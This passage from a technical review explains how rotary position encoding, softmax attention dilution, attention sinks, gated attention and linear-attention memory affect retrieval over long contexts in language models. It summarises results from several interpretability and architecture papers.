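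Wu, Du and Peng also measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 49 task settings. Reasoning was more prone to reversal than the other tasks, and retrieval among several keys was more prone to insensitivity. The ranking of tasks was broadly similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.66. But tasks that asked for the item next to a given one ranked among the three most prone to reversal in Qwen and between 34th and 38th in Llama.

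The researchers then adjusted selected heads without retraining. They weakened the fast pairs or stopped them rotating for tasks prone to reversal, and strengthened the fast pairs for other tasks. Accuracy rose in 63% of settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65% for Llama, by up to 25. These gains are probably too high, because for each setting they report the best of several adjustments, chosen on the same examples used to measure accuracy.

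### Extending RoPE to longer contexts

Developers often extend a model's context after training it on shorter texts. The simplest method, position interpolation, divides every rotation speed by α, the factor by which the context grows. If α is 8, a distance of 8,000 tokens produces the same angles that 1,000 tokens produced in training. However, the slower rotation also makes nearby positions harder to distinguish. In the table, the fast pair's score at a distance of one would rise from 0.54 to 0.99, almost the same as at a distance of zero.

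Interpolation works well if the relevant distances grow with the length of the text. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie find that they roughly do in natural language. In a long string of short arithmetic problems they don't, because adding more problems doesn't make each one longer. Llama-2-7B did well on such problems within its normal context of 4,096 tokens but failed beyond it. With interpolation it solved some beyond that limit, but its accuracy dropped at every length.

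YaRN, a widely used method by Peng and colleagues (2023), treats pairs differently depending on their speed. It leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, which preserves fine resolution. It divides the speeds of the slowest pairs by the full factor and adjusts those in between by an intermediate amount. Urrutia and colleagues note that YaRN also rescales the attention scores, which addresses a separate problem with long contexts.

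Another option is to raise the base. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each context length. With a smaller base, a model may still have low perplexity on long texts but fail to retrieve anything from them. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) argues that the minimum also depends on the number of layers, because signal loss accumulates across layers.

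### Three ways to find a bound item

Position can also mean an item's place in a list. To answer a question about "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", a model has to connect each person with the right item, which researchers call binding. Studies of short lists had concluded that models do this by place, locating Joe in the second clause and then retrieving that clause's item.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that this positional mechanism only partly explains retrieval from longer lists. Models also use a lexical mechanism, which uses the queried word to find the clause that contains it, and a reflexive mechanism, in which an earlier step locates the answer and stores a pointer to it that a later step follows to retrieve the word.

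Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the three with activation patching. Their original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. They saved the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt, just before the layer that retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. The model's new answer then depends on what the inserted state carries:

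| Content of the inserted state | Match in the original list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's place in the second prompt (second) | the second clause, about Joe | jam |
| the queried word, "Ann" | Ann's clause | ale |
| a pointer to the answer, "pie" | the word "pie" | pie |
| nothing that affects the answer | Tim's clause, as before | tea |

An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, because the inserted state might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer. The researchers therefore replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. After the patch the model did not answer "cod", so the state must have held a pointer with no target in the original prompt. When they patched one layer later, the model answered "cod", because by that layer it had already retrieved the word from the second prompt.

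They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 clauses. The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where it tended to lead to clauses near the right one. The other two mechanisms were more precise, and their relative importance depended on word order. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim", which comes before "tea". Information flows only forwards, so the model can't store "tea" at the word "Tim" for a lexical match. In such cases the models relied on the reflexive mechanism.

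A simple formula reproduces the mixture. With i for a clause, and P, L and R for the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

N is a bell curve centred on P. Its width σ and the weights w_lex and w_ref vary with the place in the list. Each square bracket equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. For Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual distribution of answers, where 1 is a perfect match. A positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, which was worse than assuming every clause is equally likely.

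Adding 10,000 tokens of filler text between the clauses weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated the positional signal in the first half of the list, except at the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make more mistakes about facts in the middle of a long context. Urrutia and colleagues offer another possible cause. They trained one-head models to return the item at a given place in a list. When the rotation was too slow, accuracy fell most in the middle of the list.

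### The lookback circuit

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a positional mechanism through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, using internal marks that the paper calls ordering IDs.

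The circuit relies on a step called a lookback, in which the model copies the same piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to content that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the token where the model needs that content. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and when the query and key match, it brings the content to the pointer's token.

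In the stories, the model performs two lookbacks in a row:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and objects hold their ordering IDs. By layers 33 to 38, the model has copied these IDs to the token for the matching drink, next to the drink's own ID.
2. The question supplies pointers for the character and object it asks about. The last token matches them with the addresses and retrieves the drink's ordering ID, which it holds from layer 34 to layer 52.
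3. Between layers 52 and 56, the last token uses the drink's ID as a new pointer and retrieves the drink itself.

The best evidence for the third step is an answer that was correct for neither prompt in the experiment. The correct answer was "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other story. Prakash and colleagues took the state at the last token of the other story and inserted it into the original run. When they inserted it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the state at those layers carried "first drink" rather than the word "tea". Inserting it after layer 56 produced "tea".

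A lookback suits a model that reads a story before it sees the question, because the model can store addresses for many possible questions and later retrieve only the information it needs. Prakash and colleagues found similar results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. But their main stories had only two characters and two drinks, and Gur-Arieh's results suggest that retrieval by position becomes much less reliable in longer lists.

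### Models that vary position encoding by layer

These studies of binding all used models with RoPE in every layer. Many newer models vary the encoding across layers. Some of their layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, while the remaining "global" layers attend to the whole context. In one common design, the window layers use RoPE and the global layers use NoPE. RoPE then handles only distances within the window, however long the context is.

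Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, asked how such designs change retrieval. They ran the patching test on 22 models from eight families, with 29 tasks, lists of 20 entries and 1,000 samples per task. Thirteen models used RoPE uniformly. The other nine varied it by layer: Gemma 3 uses a different base in its global layers, Gemma 4 also rotates only part of each query and key there, and Command R7B and SmolLM3 use NoPE in some layers. For each model they counted the answers that followed the positional (P), lexical (L) and reflexive (R) mechanisms and calculated

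positional ratio = P / (L + R)

In Qwen2.5-72B the shares were 46.0%, 8.4% and 16.4%, which gives a ratio of 1.85, the highest of any model. Gemma-4 2B had the lowest, at 0.28. The ratio was at least 0.59 in every model with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in every model whose encoding varied.

The two groups do not overlap in the pooled results, but the gap between them is narrow and does not hold for every task. Size also matters, as Llama-3.1's ratio rises from 0.59 at 8 billion parameters to 1.05 at 70 billion, a much larger difference than the gap between the groups. Seven of the nine models with varied encoding are Gemmas, so the developer's other choices could contribute to the difference. However, Gemma 2, which has uniform RoPE, has higher ratios (0.65 to 0.98) than Gemma 3 (0.34 to 0.48). The ratio also excludes answers that fit none of the three mechanisms, which made up 6.5% to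 43% of the total.

Stronger evidence comes from a controlled comparison by Enouen and Galhotra, who used 665-million-parameter models that Qiao and colleagues had trained identically except for their attention design. The windowed designs alternated between global layers and layers with a 128-token window. Training used contexts of 16,000 tokens, followed by a short extension to 32,000. Enouen and Galhotra tested the models on a list of objects in boxes.

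| Design | Ratio at 16K | Ratio at 32K | Place in list, probe accuracy at 16K | Object, probe accuracy at 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, all layers global | 0.30 | 0.26 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| RoPE, half the layers windowed | 0.40 | 0.27 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| RoPE in windowed layers, NoPE in global ones | 0.14 | 0.13 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

The windows alone did not lower the ratio, but removing RoPE from the global layers as well cut it by about half. All the ratios are low because this task favours the lexical mechanism.

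The last two columns point to a possible reason. Enouen and Galhotra trained probes on the residual stream at each box to read either the box's place in the list (its ordering ID) or the object in the box. In the NoPE design, the place was harder to read but the object was not. They suggest that ordering IDs are hard to form when the layers with position information attend to only 128 tokens and the layers that attend to the whole context have no explicit position information. The probe evidence is correlational, and they have not yet tested the explanation's prediction that smaller windows would strengthen the shift.

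Switching from uniform RoPE to the NoPE design improved some results and worsened others. It raised the RULER benchmark score at 16,000 tokens from 47.1 to 58.3, mostly through gains in question answering and needle tests. When one key had several values and the model had to return them all, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 80.8%. Scores for tracking the values of variables and counting words did not consistently improve.

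To look for the losses, Enouen and Galhotra hid four keys in a text, each made of four words joined by hyphens, and asked for the value of one. When the keys shared no words, uniform RoPE scored 97.0% and the NoPE design 88.2%. When they shared two words, the scores fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. The NoPE design's larger drop would be expected if it relies more on content, since similar keys are then easier to confuse.

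Other results fit that explanation less well. The design with windows and RoPE everywhere scored 75.4% with two shared words, so about a third of the loss appeared without any shift in mechanism. At 32,000 tokens, confusions between keys made up most of the NoPE design's errors and about half of the windowed RoPE design's, but they also made up most of the uniform RoPE model's errors. One of the NoPE design's largest gains was on a RULER task with several competing keys.

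Enouen and Galhotra also briefly tested three linear hybrids, which include fixed-size memory layers. None showed the same shift. The ratio was 0.72 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.60 for Granite-4.0-H 1B and 0.59 for RecurrentGemma-2B. Granite's attention layers use NoPE, so removing RoPE from the layers that see the whole context does not always produce a low ratio. Its memory layers process tokens in order, which may give the model another source of position information. In Granite and RecurrentGemma, nearly half of the answers fitted none of the three mechanisms.

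## Why attention to relevant text weakens as the context grows

Language models become less accurate as their input grows, often well before it reaches the advertised limit. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a task that needs very little reasoning. The model has to follow links between points in a long list, from a start to a destination four steps away. Every point on the route has only one outgoing link, so at each step the model just has to find the link that starts where the last one ended. Qwen3-8B gave the whole route correctly 57% of the time when the input was 4,000 tokens long, 19% at 16,000 and 1% at 32,000. The larger Qwen3-32B fell from 80% to 21%. Both models can read 32,000 tokens without any extension method.

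With questions about real documents, length seems to matter much less. In *Beyond Context Length* (October 2026), Qin, Barker and colleagues tested four recent models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 6,550 questions with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, they estimated how much of the text the answer depends on, how widely that evidence is scattered, and how many sequential reasoning steps are needed. Within each task, they then compared scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles of context length and of each of these properties, holding the others constant. Scores fell by 1.7 percentage points with longer contexts, 2.1 with more evidence, 1.6 with more steps and 1.1 with more widely scattered evidence.

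Longer contexts also lowered scores more when the evidence was scattered (2.0 points) than when it was close together (1.1 points). Qin and colleagues call the 2.0-point drop a sharp decline, though the drop is small. The comparison may understate the effect of length because it covers only the middle half of the lengths in each task. It also uses different questions at different lengths, so other differences between the questions could hide part of the effect or exaggerate it.

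The two studies' results probably differ so much because of the irrelevant text in their contexts. In the list of links, every wrong entry looks much like the right one, while most of a long financial report looks nothing like the passage a question is about.

Earlier research focused on where a fact sits in the context, particularly the "lost in the middle" effect. Ye and colleagues note that this effect is weaker in current models such as Qwen3-8B, but these models still lose accuracy as the context grows.

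### How softmax dilutes attention

Part of the explanation lies in the softmax formula. Suppose that one token in a context of n tokens is relevant, and that its score (q·k / √d) is higher by Δ than the score of each of the other n − 1 tokens. Its attention weight is then

weight = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With Δ = 10, the relevant token gets about 22,000 times as much weight as any single competitor. Its weight is 0.85 in a context of 4,000 tokens but only 0.15 at 128,000 tokens, although the head matches the token just as well, and this fall is called attention dilution. To keep the weight at 0.85, Δ would have to rise by ln 32, or about 3.5, because there are 32 times as many competitors.

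In real text, competing tokens have different scores, and those closest in score to the relevant token matter most. A token that scores 2 below the relevant one takes as much attention weight as about 3,000 tokens that score 10 below it. A few near-duplicates of the relevant text can therefore weaken attention to it as much as thousands of tokens of unrelated text.

A model could learn larger gaps, but only up to a point, because its queries and keys have a limited size. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, the ratio of the weights' entropy to its maximum, ln n, tends to one as n grows. Entropy measures how widely the weights spread, and it is highest when attention is perfectly even. Because the result describes a limit, it does not give the length at which a particular model will begin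 to have problems.

### Scaling scores with the length of the context

Since the gap has to grow with the logarithm of n, an obvious remedy is to multiply all the scores by s ln n, where s is a constant. The gap becomes sΔ ln n, and the weight of the relevant token is approximately

weight ≈ 1 / (1 + n^(1 − sΔ))

If sΔ is greater than one, the weight rises as the context grows. If it is less than one, the weight still falls, but more slowly. The next table uses Δ = 10 and a value of s that leaves the scores unchanged at 4,000 tokens.

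| Context length | Weight without scaling | Weight with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 32,000 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 128,000 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Several methods multiply attention scores by a factor that grows with the context length n. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax (2025) uses s log n and learns s in training. Early Qwen models applied a log n factor only beyond their training length. YaRN, which extends RoPE, multiplies both queries and keys by a factor that depends on log n, so its scores grow with (log n)².

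Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, proved that log n is the right order of growth in a simplified model. In it, each token's query, key and value are all the same normalised vector, and any two different tokens have the same similarity ρ. A token therefore scores 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. When the scores are multiplied by γ ln n, the gap is γ(1 − ρ) ln n, and the result depends on whether this is larger than ln n:

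- If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), each token spreads its attention almost evenly. All tokens receive nearly the same average and, without a residual stream, become identical after one layer.
- If γ is above 1/(1 − ρ), each token attends only to itself, so no information moves between tokens.
- At the threshold, each token gives half its attention to itself and half to the rest.

With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2. After one layer without a residual stream, the similarity between tokens is 1 below the threshold, 0.8 at it and 0.5 above it. A residual stream makes the collapse milder. When the similarities vary within a fixed range, the change between regimes also occurs at a factor of order log n.

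Other analyses had reached different answers. Some that treated scores as random draws from a bell curve arrived at √(log n), and YaRN's (log n)² fits neither result. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top. Let N(t) be the number of tokens within t of the highest score, including the highest itself. The critical scale is

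Λ = the maximum over t > 0 of ln N(t) / t

Softmax cannot separate the highest-scoring token from the second-highest if the scaling factor grows more slowly than Λ, and it puts all the weight on a single token if the factor grows faster.

Suppose 10 tokens score 1 below the top score and another 10,000 score 5 below it. The ratio is ln 11 / 1 = 2.4 at t = 1 and ln 10,011 / 5 = 1.8 at t = 5. Λ is the larger value, 2.4, so the 10 tokens closest to the top score determine it.

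Each of the competing laws corresponds to a different pattern of scores. If all competitors stay a fixed distance Δ below the top score, Λ is ln n / Δ, which gives the log n law. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest one moves further from the average as n grows, so Λ only needs to be of order √(log n). If Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, Λ has to grow as (log n)².

Hayase and Karakida found that the best power of log n was above 1 in one model and below 1 in another. When they ran Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens, it predicted text best with log n raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with a separate learnable factor for each position up to 1,024, and log n raised to a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted those factors best. The two experiments measured different things, but neither supports log n as a universal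 rule.

### Why heads need different scaling

A single factor for the whole model assumes that all heads should stay equally focused. This suits a retrieval head looking for one fact, but a head that summarises the whole context should spread its attention more widely as the context grows. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, measure the difference with a head's effective length, one version of which is

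effective length = 1 / Σᵢ aᵢ²

A head's effective length is n if it attends evenly to n tokens and 1 if all its weight is on one token. In Llama-3-8B, one first-layer head had an effective length in the hundreds of tokens, which grew roughly in proportion to the context. A head near the end of the network stayed between 1 and 2 at every context length. Strong scaling would help heads like the later one stay focused, but it would prevent heads like the first-layer one from spreading their attention over many tokens.

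AdaRoPE therefore learns separate scaling and rotation speeds for each head. Wang and colleagues trained only these settings in Llama-3-8B, which can normally read 8,000 tokens, using 100 samples from a collection of books. On the RULER benchmark at 64,000 tokens, the model scored 51.9 with AdaRoPE and 12.8 with YaRN. At 8,000 tokens, the original model scored 82.4, compared with 82.1 with AdaRoPE and 75.8 with YaRN.

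This comparison favours AdaRoPE, because the YaRN version had no training. When both versions received the same amount of further training, AdaRoPE scored 69.1 at 64,000 tokens and YaRN scored 61.6. The scaling matters as well as the rotation speeds. In tests on the smaller SmolLM-1.7B, replacing the learned scaling with YaRN's fixed scaling lowered the score from 15.8 to 10.0. Wang and colleagues did not report a version in which all heads share one learned scaling, so the result doesn't fully separate the benefit of learning the scaling from the benefit of varying it by head.

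Vasylenko and colleagues provide some independent support. They let each head of a 120-million-parameter model learn its own scaling. The learned patterns were very different across heads, and a simple log n curve fitted many of them poorly.

Their main proposal is to replace softmax with entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. With z for the scores and a parameter α greater than one, the weight of token i is

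weight of i = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. Take α = 2, a relevant token with a score of 3, and any number of other tokens with a score of 1. The threshold is then 2, the relevant token has a weight of 1 and the others have none. Another million tokens with a score of 1 would change nothing, while under softmax the relevant token's weight would fall almost to zero.

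Entmax can discard tokens the head needs, so Vasylenko and colleagues combine it with learned scaling for each head. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, their model recalled paired items in a synthetic task with 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens. In language modelling, they report better retrieval than softmax at eight times the training length.

### When retrieval heads find text that the model fails to use

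If attention is diluted, a head could still rank the right text above almost everything else while giving it too little weight to affect the output. Ye and colleagues tested for this in Qwen3-8B on the second of the four steps in the link-following task. They used query-focused retrieval heads, which are chosen for how much they attend from a question to its evidence. As the context grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, however, the retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5%. The total attention on that link fell steeply along with accuracy.

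Ranking in the top 5% is a loose standard, since it could mean 50th place in a list of 1,000 links. The result shows that the heads keep a useful signal, but not that they identify the right link.

Ye and colleagues' method, DySCO, is designed to make the rest of the model use this signal. For each new token, it runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention weights of the retrieval heads, with some influence from earlier steps. It selects the tokens that together hold at least 95% of this attention (97.5% in some runs), up to a limit of 8,192. It then runs the whole model with ln β added to the selected tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies their weight relative to the other tokens by β. In the earlier example, β = 32 would restore the relevant token's weight from 0.15 to 0.85 at 128,000 tokens if the method selected only that token.

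The following table shows the percentage of routes that each model gave correctly. Uniform sharpening multiplies all scores by the same factor.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| with uniform sharpening | 59 | 46 | 25 | 2 |
| with DySCO | 65 | 51 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 67 | 32 | 21 |
| with uniform sharpening | 82 | 68 | 40 | 19 |
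| with DySCO | 79 | 71 | 46 | 33 |

DySCO recovers part of the lost accuracy, usually more than uniform sharpening does. This is causal evidence that too little attention to relevant text contributes to the errors. But Qwen3-8B still failed almost completely at 32,000 tokens, so either the heads' signal was too weak there or something else had also gone wrong.

DySCO also helped when Qwen3-8B wrote a reasoning trace before answering. At 128,000 tokens with YaRN, the model's score rose by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long realistic texts, and by 3.5 points on a test of claims about whole books. The retrieval heads may account for only part of the gain. On LongBench v2 at 64,000 tokens, DySCO raised the score from 43.4 to 51.2, while a version that used random heads reached 47.0. On the link-following task at 16,000 tokens, though, random heads added only one point,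 compared with DySCO's 14.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

The link-following experiment cannot separate dilution from problems with position encoding, because distances grow along with the number of competitors. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues came closer to separating the two in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (July 2026). They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to read a collection of documents and a question, then write the four-digit code of the document that answers it. Each document's positions start from zero and the question always starts at position 300, so RoPE distances stay small however large the collection is. The documents also can't attend to one another, so adding more doesn't change the keys and values of the existing ones.

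BlockSearch trained on collections of 256 documents. The tests used up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. The table gives results for MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. The middle columns describe layer 19, where the model begins to settle on the first digit of the code.

| Documents | Some head ranks the right document first | Right document's share of the layer's attention output | Model gives the right code |
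|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 51% | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 33% | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The total size of layer 19's attention output fell by only 36%, but nearly all of what the layer added to the residual stream now came from the wrong documents.

Two things are going wrong here. Dilution reduces the weight of the right document even in heads that rank it first, which helps explain why the model does worse than its best heads. But the heads' rankings also get worse, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a document that scores higher than the right one. Sharper attention can't correct a wrong ranking. (One row of the paper's main results table puts the share of questions for which some head ranks the right document first at close to 100% for every collection size. This contradicts the text and the layer-by-layer analysis,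 which give the figures above.)

Gollapudi and colleagues also tested an ordinary search model built from the same base model. The search model scores each document separately, so it has no softmax over the collection, yet its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as the collection grew. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the growing number of similar documents rather than from dilution. Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same questions, but a model with undiluted attention might also have done much worse on the larger collection.

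Dilution seems to explain most of the gap between BlockSearch and the search model. Training BlockSearch with log n scaling raised its accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Another version reached 18.8% by using attention scores at layer 16 to pick the 256 most promising documents and ignoring the rest from layer 17 onwards. Even with log n scaling, the right document received only 1.9% of layer 19's attention, up from 0.18%.

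In both this study and DySCO, models fail to use text that some of their heads have found. Neither shows that a long context harms reasoning about text the model has retrieved, because both tasks require little beyond finding the right text. Qin and colleagues come closest to testing this. They found that performance fell slightly as length increased, even when the evidence was all close together. They did not check whether the models had found that evidence, so some of the loss could still be a retrieval failure. A more direct test would keep the question and evidence fixed, vary only the surrounding text, and count only cases in which the model could quote the evidence correctly.

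### How attention sinks form

Attention sinks, which take up the weight of heads that have nothing useful to attend to, usually form on the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the circuit behind the sink in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Unlike models with RoPE, GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position and adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer. Each head also has a query bias, a constant vector that it adds to every query. The sink forms in three steps:

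1. The feed-forward block in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with three extremely large entries.
2. In later layers, the key matrices convert these entries into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.
3. Every query contains the bias, so every token gives position 1 a high score, whatever the token itself is looking for.

The researchers tested each step by changing the model while it read 300 short texts.

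| Change to the model | Average attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.563 |
| remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| use position 2's vector at position 1 | 0.017 |
| swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
| erase the first token's own vector | 0.561 |
| zero the three key-matrix columns that read the large entries | 0.367 |
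| zero three random columns | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the first token's position and hardly at all on which token it is. It relies on the position signal after the feed-forward block has processed it, since swapping the raw vectors had almost no effect. Removing the query bias still left nearly half of the sink, so other components must contribute too.

This circuit cannot be the general explanation for sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, without feed-forward blocks and without position encodings. Training seems to produce a sink using whatever components the model has, which suggests that sinks serve a purpose.

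### What attention sinks do

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the attention sink at the first token prevents over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens. If every head did this in every layer, the tokens' vectors would become more and more alike, as they do in Chen and colleagues' simplified model when the scaling is too weak. The first token usually has a very small value vector, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream and is in effect switched off.

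If this is right, larger models and models trained on longer contexts should have more sinks, because they have more opportunities to mix information between tokens. Barbero and colleagues found both patterns. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Models trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the training context grew.

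They also changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the special token that normally starts every text. This fits the account, but removing the token also gives the model an input unlike those it saw in training. In one of their own small models, the removal raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so general disruption could partly explain the wider spread.

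In a related account, the sink lets an individual head do nothing until a particular condition is met. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends strongly to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a proof by Ran-Milo that softmax attention needs sinks for certain tasks of this kind. The two accounts are compatible, since a model whose heads are usually inactive would also mix less information between tokens.

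*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that other researchers have suggested a sink stores information for the model to collect later. This can't be the main purpose of a sink on the first token, because that token can attend only to itself and so holds no information about the text that follows. A sink further into the text could serve that purpose.

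Dilution also affects sinks. If a sink scores 12 above every other token, it receives 98% of a head's attention at 4,000 tokens, 56% at 128,000 and 14% at a million. A head that was inactive in a short context would therefore start adding an average of unrelated text in a very long one. Sinks also don't protect the weight of relevant text. Gollapudi and colleagues gave each layer of BlockSearch an artificial sink, a learned constant in the softmax denominator that has no value vector. Accuracy at 10,000 documents rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%, far less than with log n scaling.

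### Whether gated attention removes sinks

If sinks exist to switch heads off, a model with another way to do this shouldn't need them. Gated attention provides one. With g for a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, a head's output becomes

output = g × Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

When the gate value g is close to zero, the head adds nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. Qiu and colleagues tested gating in a model with 15 billion parameters, as reported by Rizwan and colleagues. It reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The average size of the largest internal activations, which usually accompany sinks, fell from about 1,053 to about 94. With a single gate shared by all heads, the activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of attention, which suggests that sinks and large activations are at least partly separate.

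The gated model also scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, beyond its training length, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model. The gate does not change the relative weights of the tokens, so it cannot directly reverse dilution. These scores do not show why retrieval improved, but they are evidence against the idea that deep models need sinks themselves, although the models may still need some way to switch heads off.

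Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect of gating on sinks. But their models had only about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large ones. They also note that the developers of Kimi K3, which combines gated attention with recurrent layers and can read a million tokens, published benchmark scores at that length but no measurements of its sinks.

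## Retrieval in models with recurrent or sparse attention layers

Full attention requires more computation and data movement as the context grows. To read a prompt of n tokens, each head makes about n²/2 comparisons between queries and keys, or 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. When the model generates text, the hardware must reload the whole KV cache for each new token. With the 13-gigabyte cache from the earlier example, generating a 10,000-token trace means moving about 130 terabytes. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that this loading takes up most of the running time during generation.

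Developers reduce the memory and computation needed for long contexts in two main ways. Recurrent layers, which include linear attention and state-space layers, replace the key-value cache with a memory of fixed size. Sparse attention keeps the cache but lets each token read only part of it. With either method, a head may be unable to retrieve a fact that is in the context.

### How a linear-attention layer stores the past

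A linear-attention head computes a query, key and value for each token, as an ordinary head does. But it doesn't keep the keys and values separately. It adds their product to a single matrix S, and reads from the matrix with the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ
outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here vkᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ. Multiplying out the second line shows that the output is the sum of all past values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query. There is no softmax, so values whose keys match the query only slightly still contribute to the output. If queries, keys and values have 128 entries each, S holds 16,384 numbers however long the context is. An ordinary head's cache exceeds that size after 64 tokens.

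Suppose a head stores locker numbers. Anna's key is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1) and Cara's is (0.6, 0.8). Each value is a single number, so S has one row.

| Stored so far | S | Read for Anna | Read for Ben | Read for Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 7, Ben 4 | (7, 4) | 7 | 4 | not stored |
| Cara 9 as well, by simple addition | (12.4, 11.2) | 12.4 | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| Cara 9 as well, by the delta rule | (7.96, 5.28) | 7.96 | 5.28 | 9 |

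The first two keys are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Cara's key overlaps with both, and adding it spoils all three answers. The delta rule limits the damage by first reading what the matrix already returns for the new key, then adding only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to apply, and the table uses β = 1. Before the update, the matrix returns 7.4 for Cara, so the correction is only 1.6. The delta rule also handles changes to stored values better. If Anna moves from locker 7 to locker 2, simple addition leaves 9 in the matrix for her, while the delta rule leaves 2.

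No update rule could get all three lockers right. The matrix (a, b) would have to satisfy a = 7, b = 4 and 0.6a + 0.8b = 9, but with a = 7 and b = 4 the sum is 7.4. In general, a matrix with d-entry keys can store at most d arbitrary key-value pairs exactly. If the keys are random vectors of length one and the pairs are stored by simple addition, n other pairs add noise of about √(n/d) times the length of a value. For d = 128, the noise is half as large as the value with 32 other pairs and equally large with 128. Recall gets worse gradually because a model has many such matrices and its output only has to be closer to the right word than to any other.

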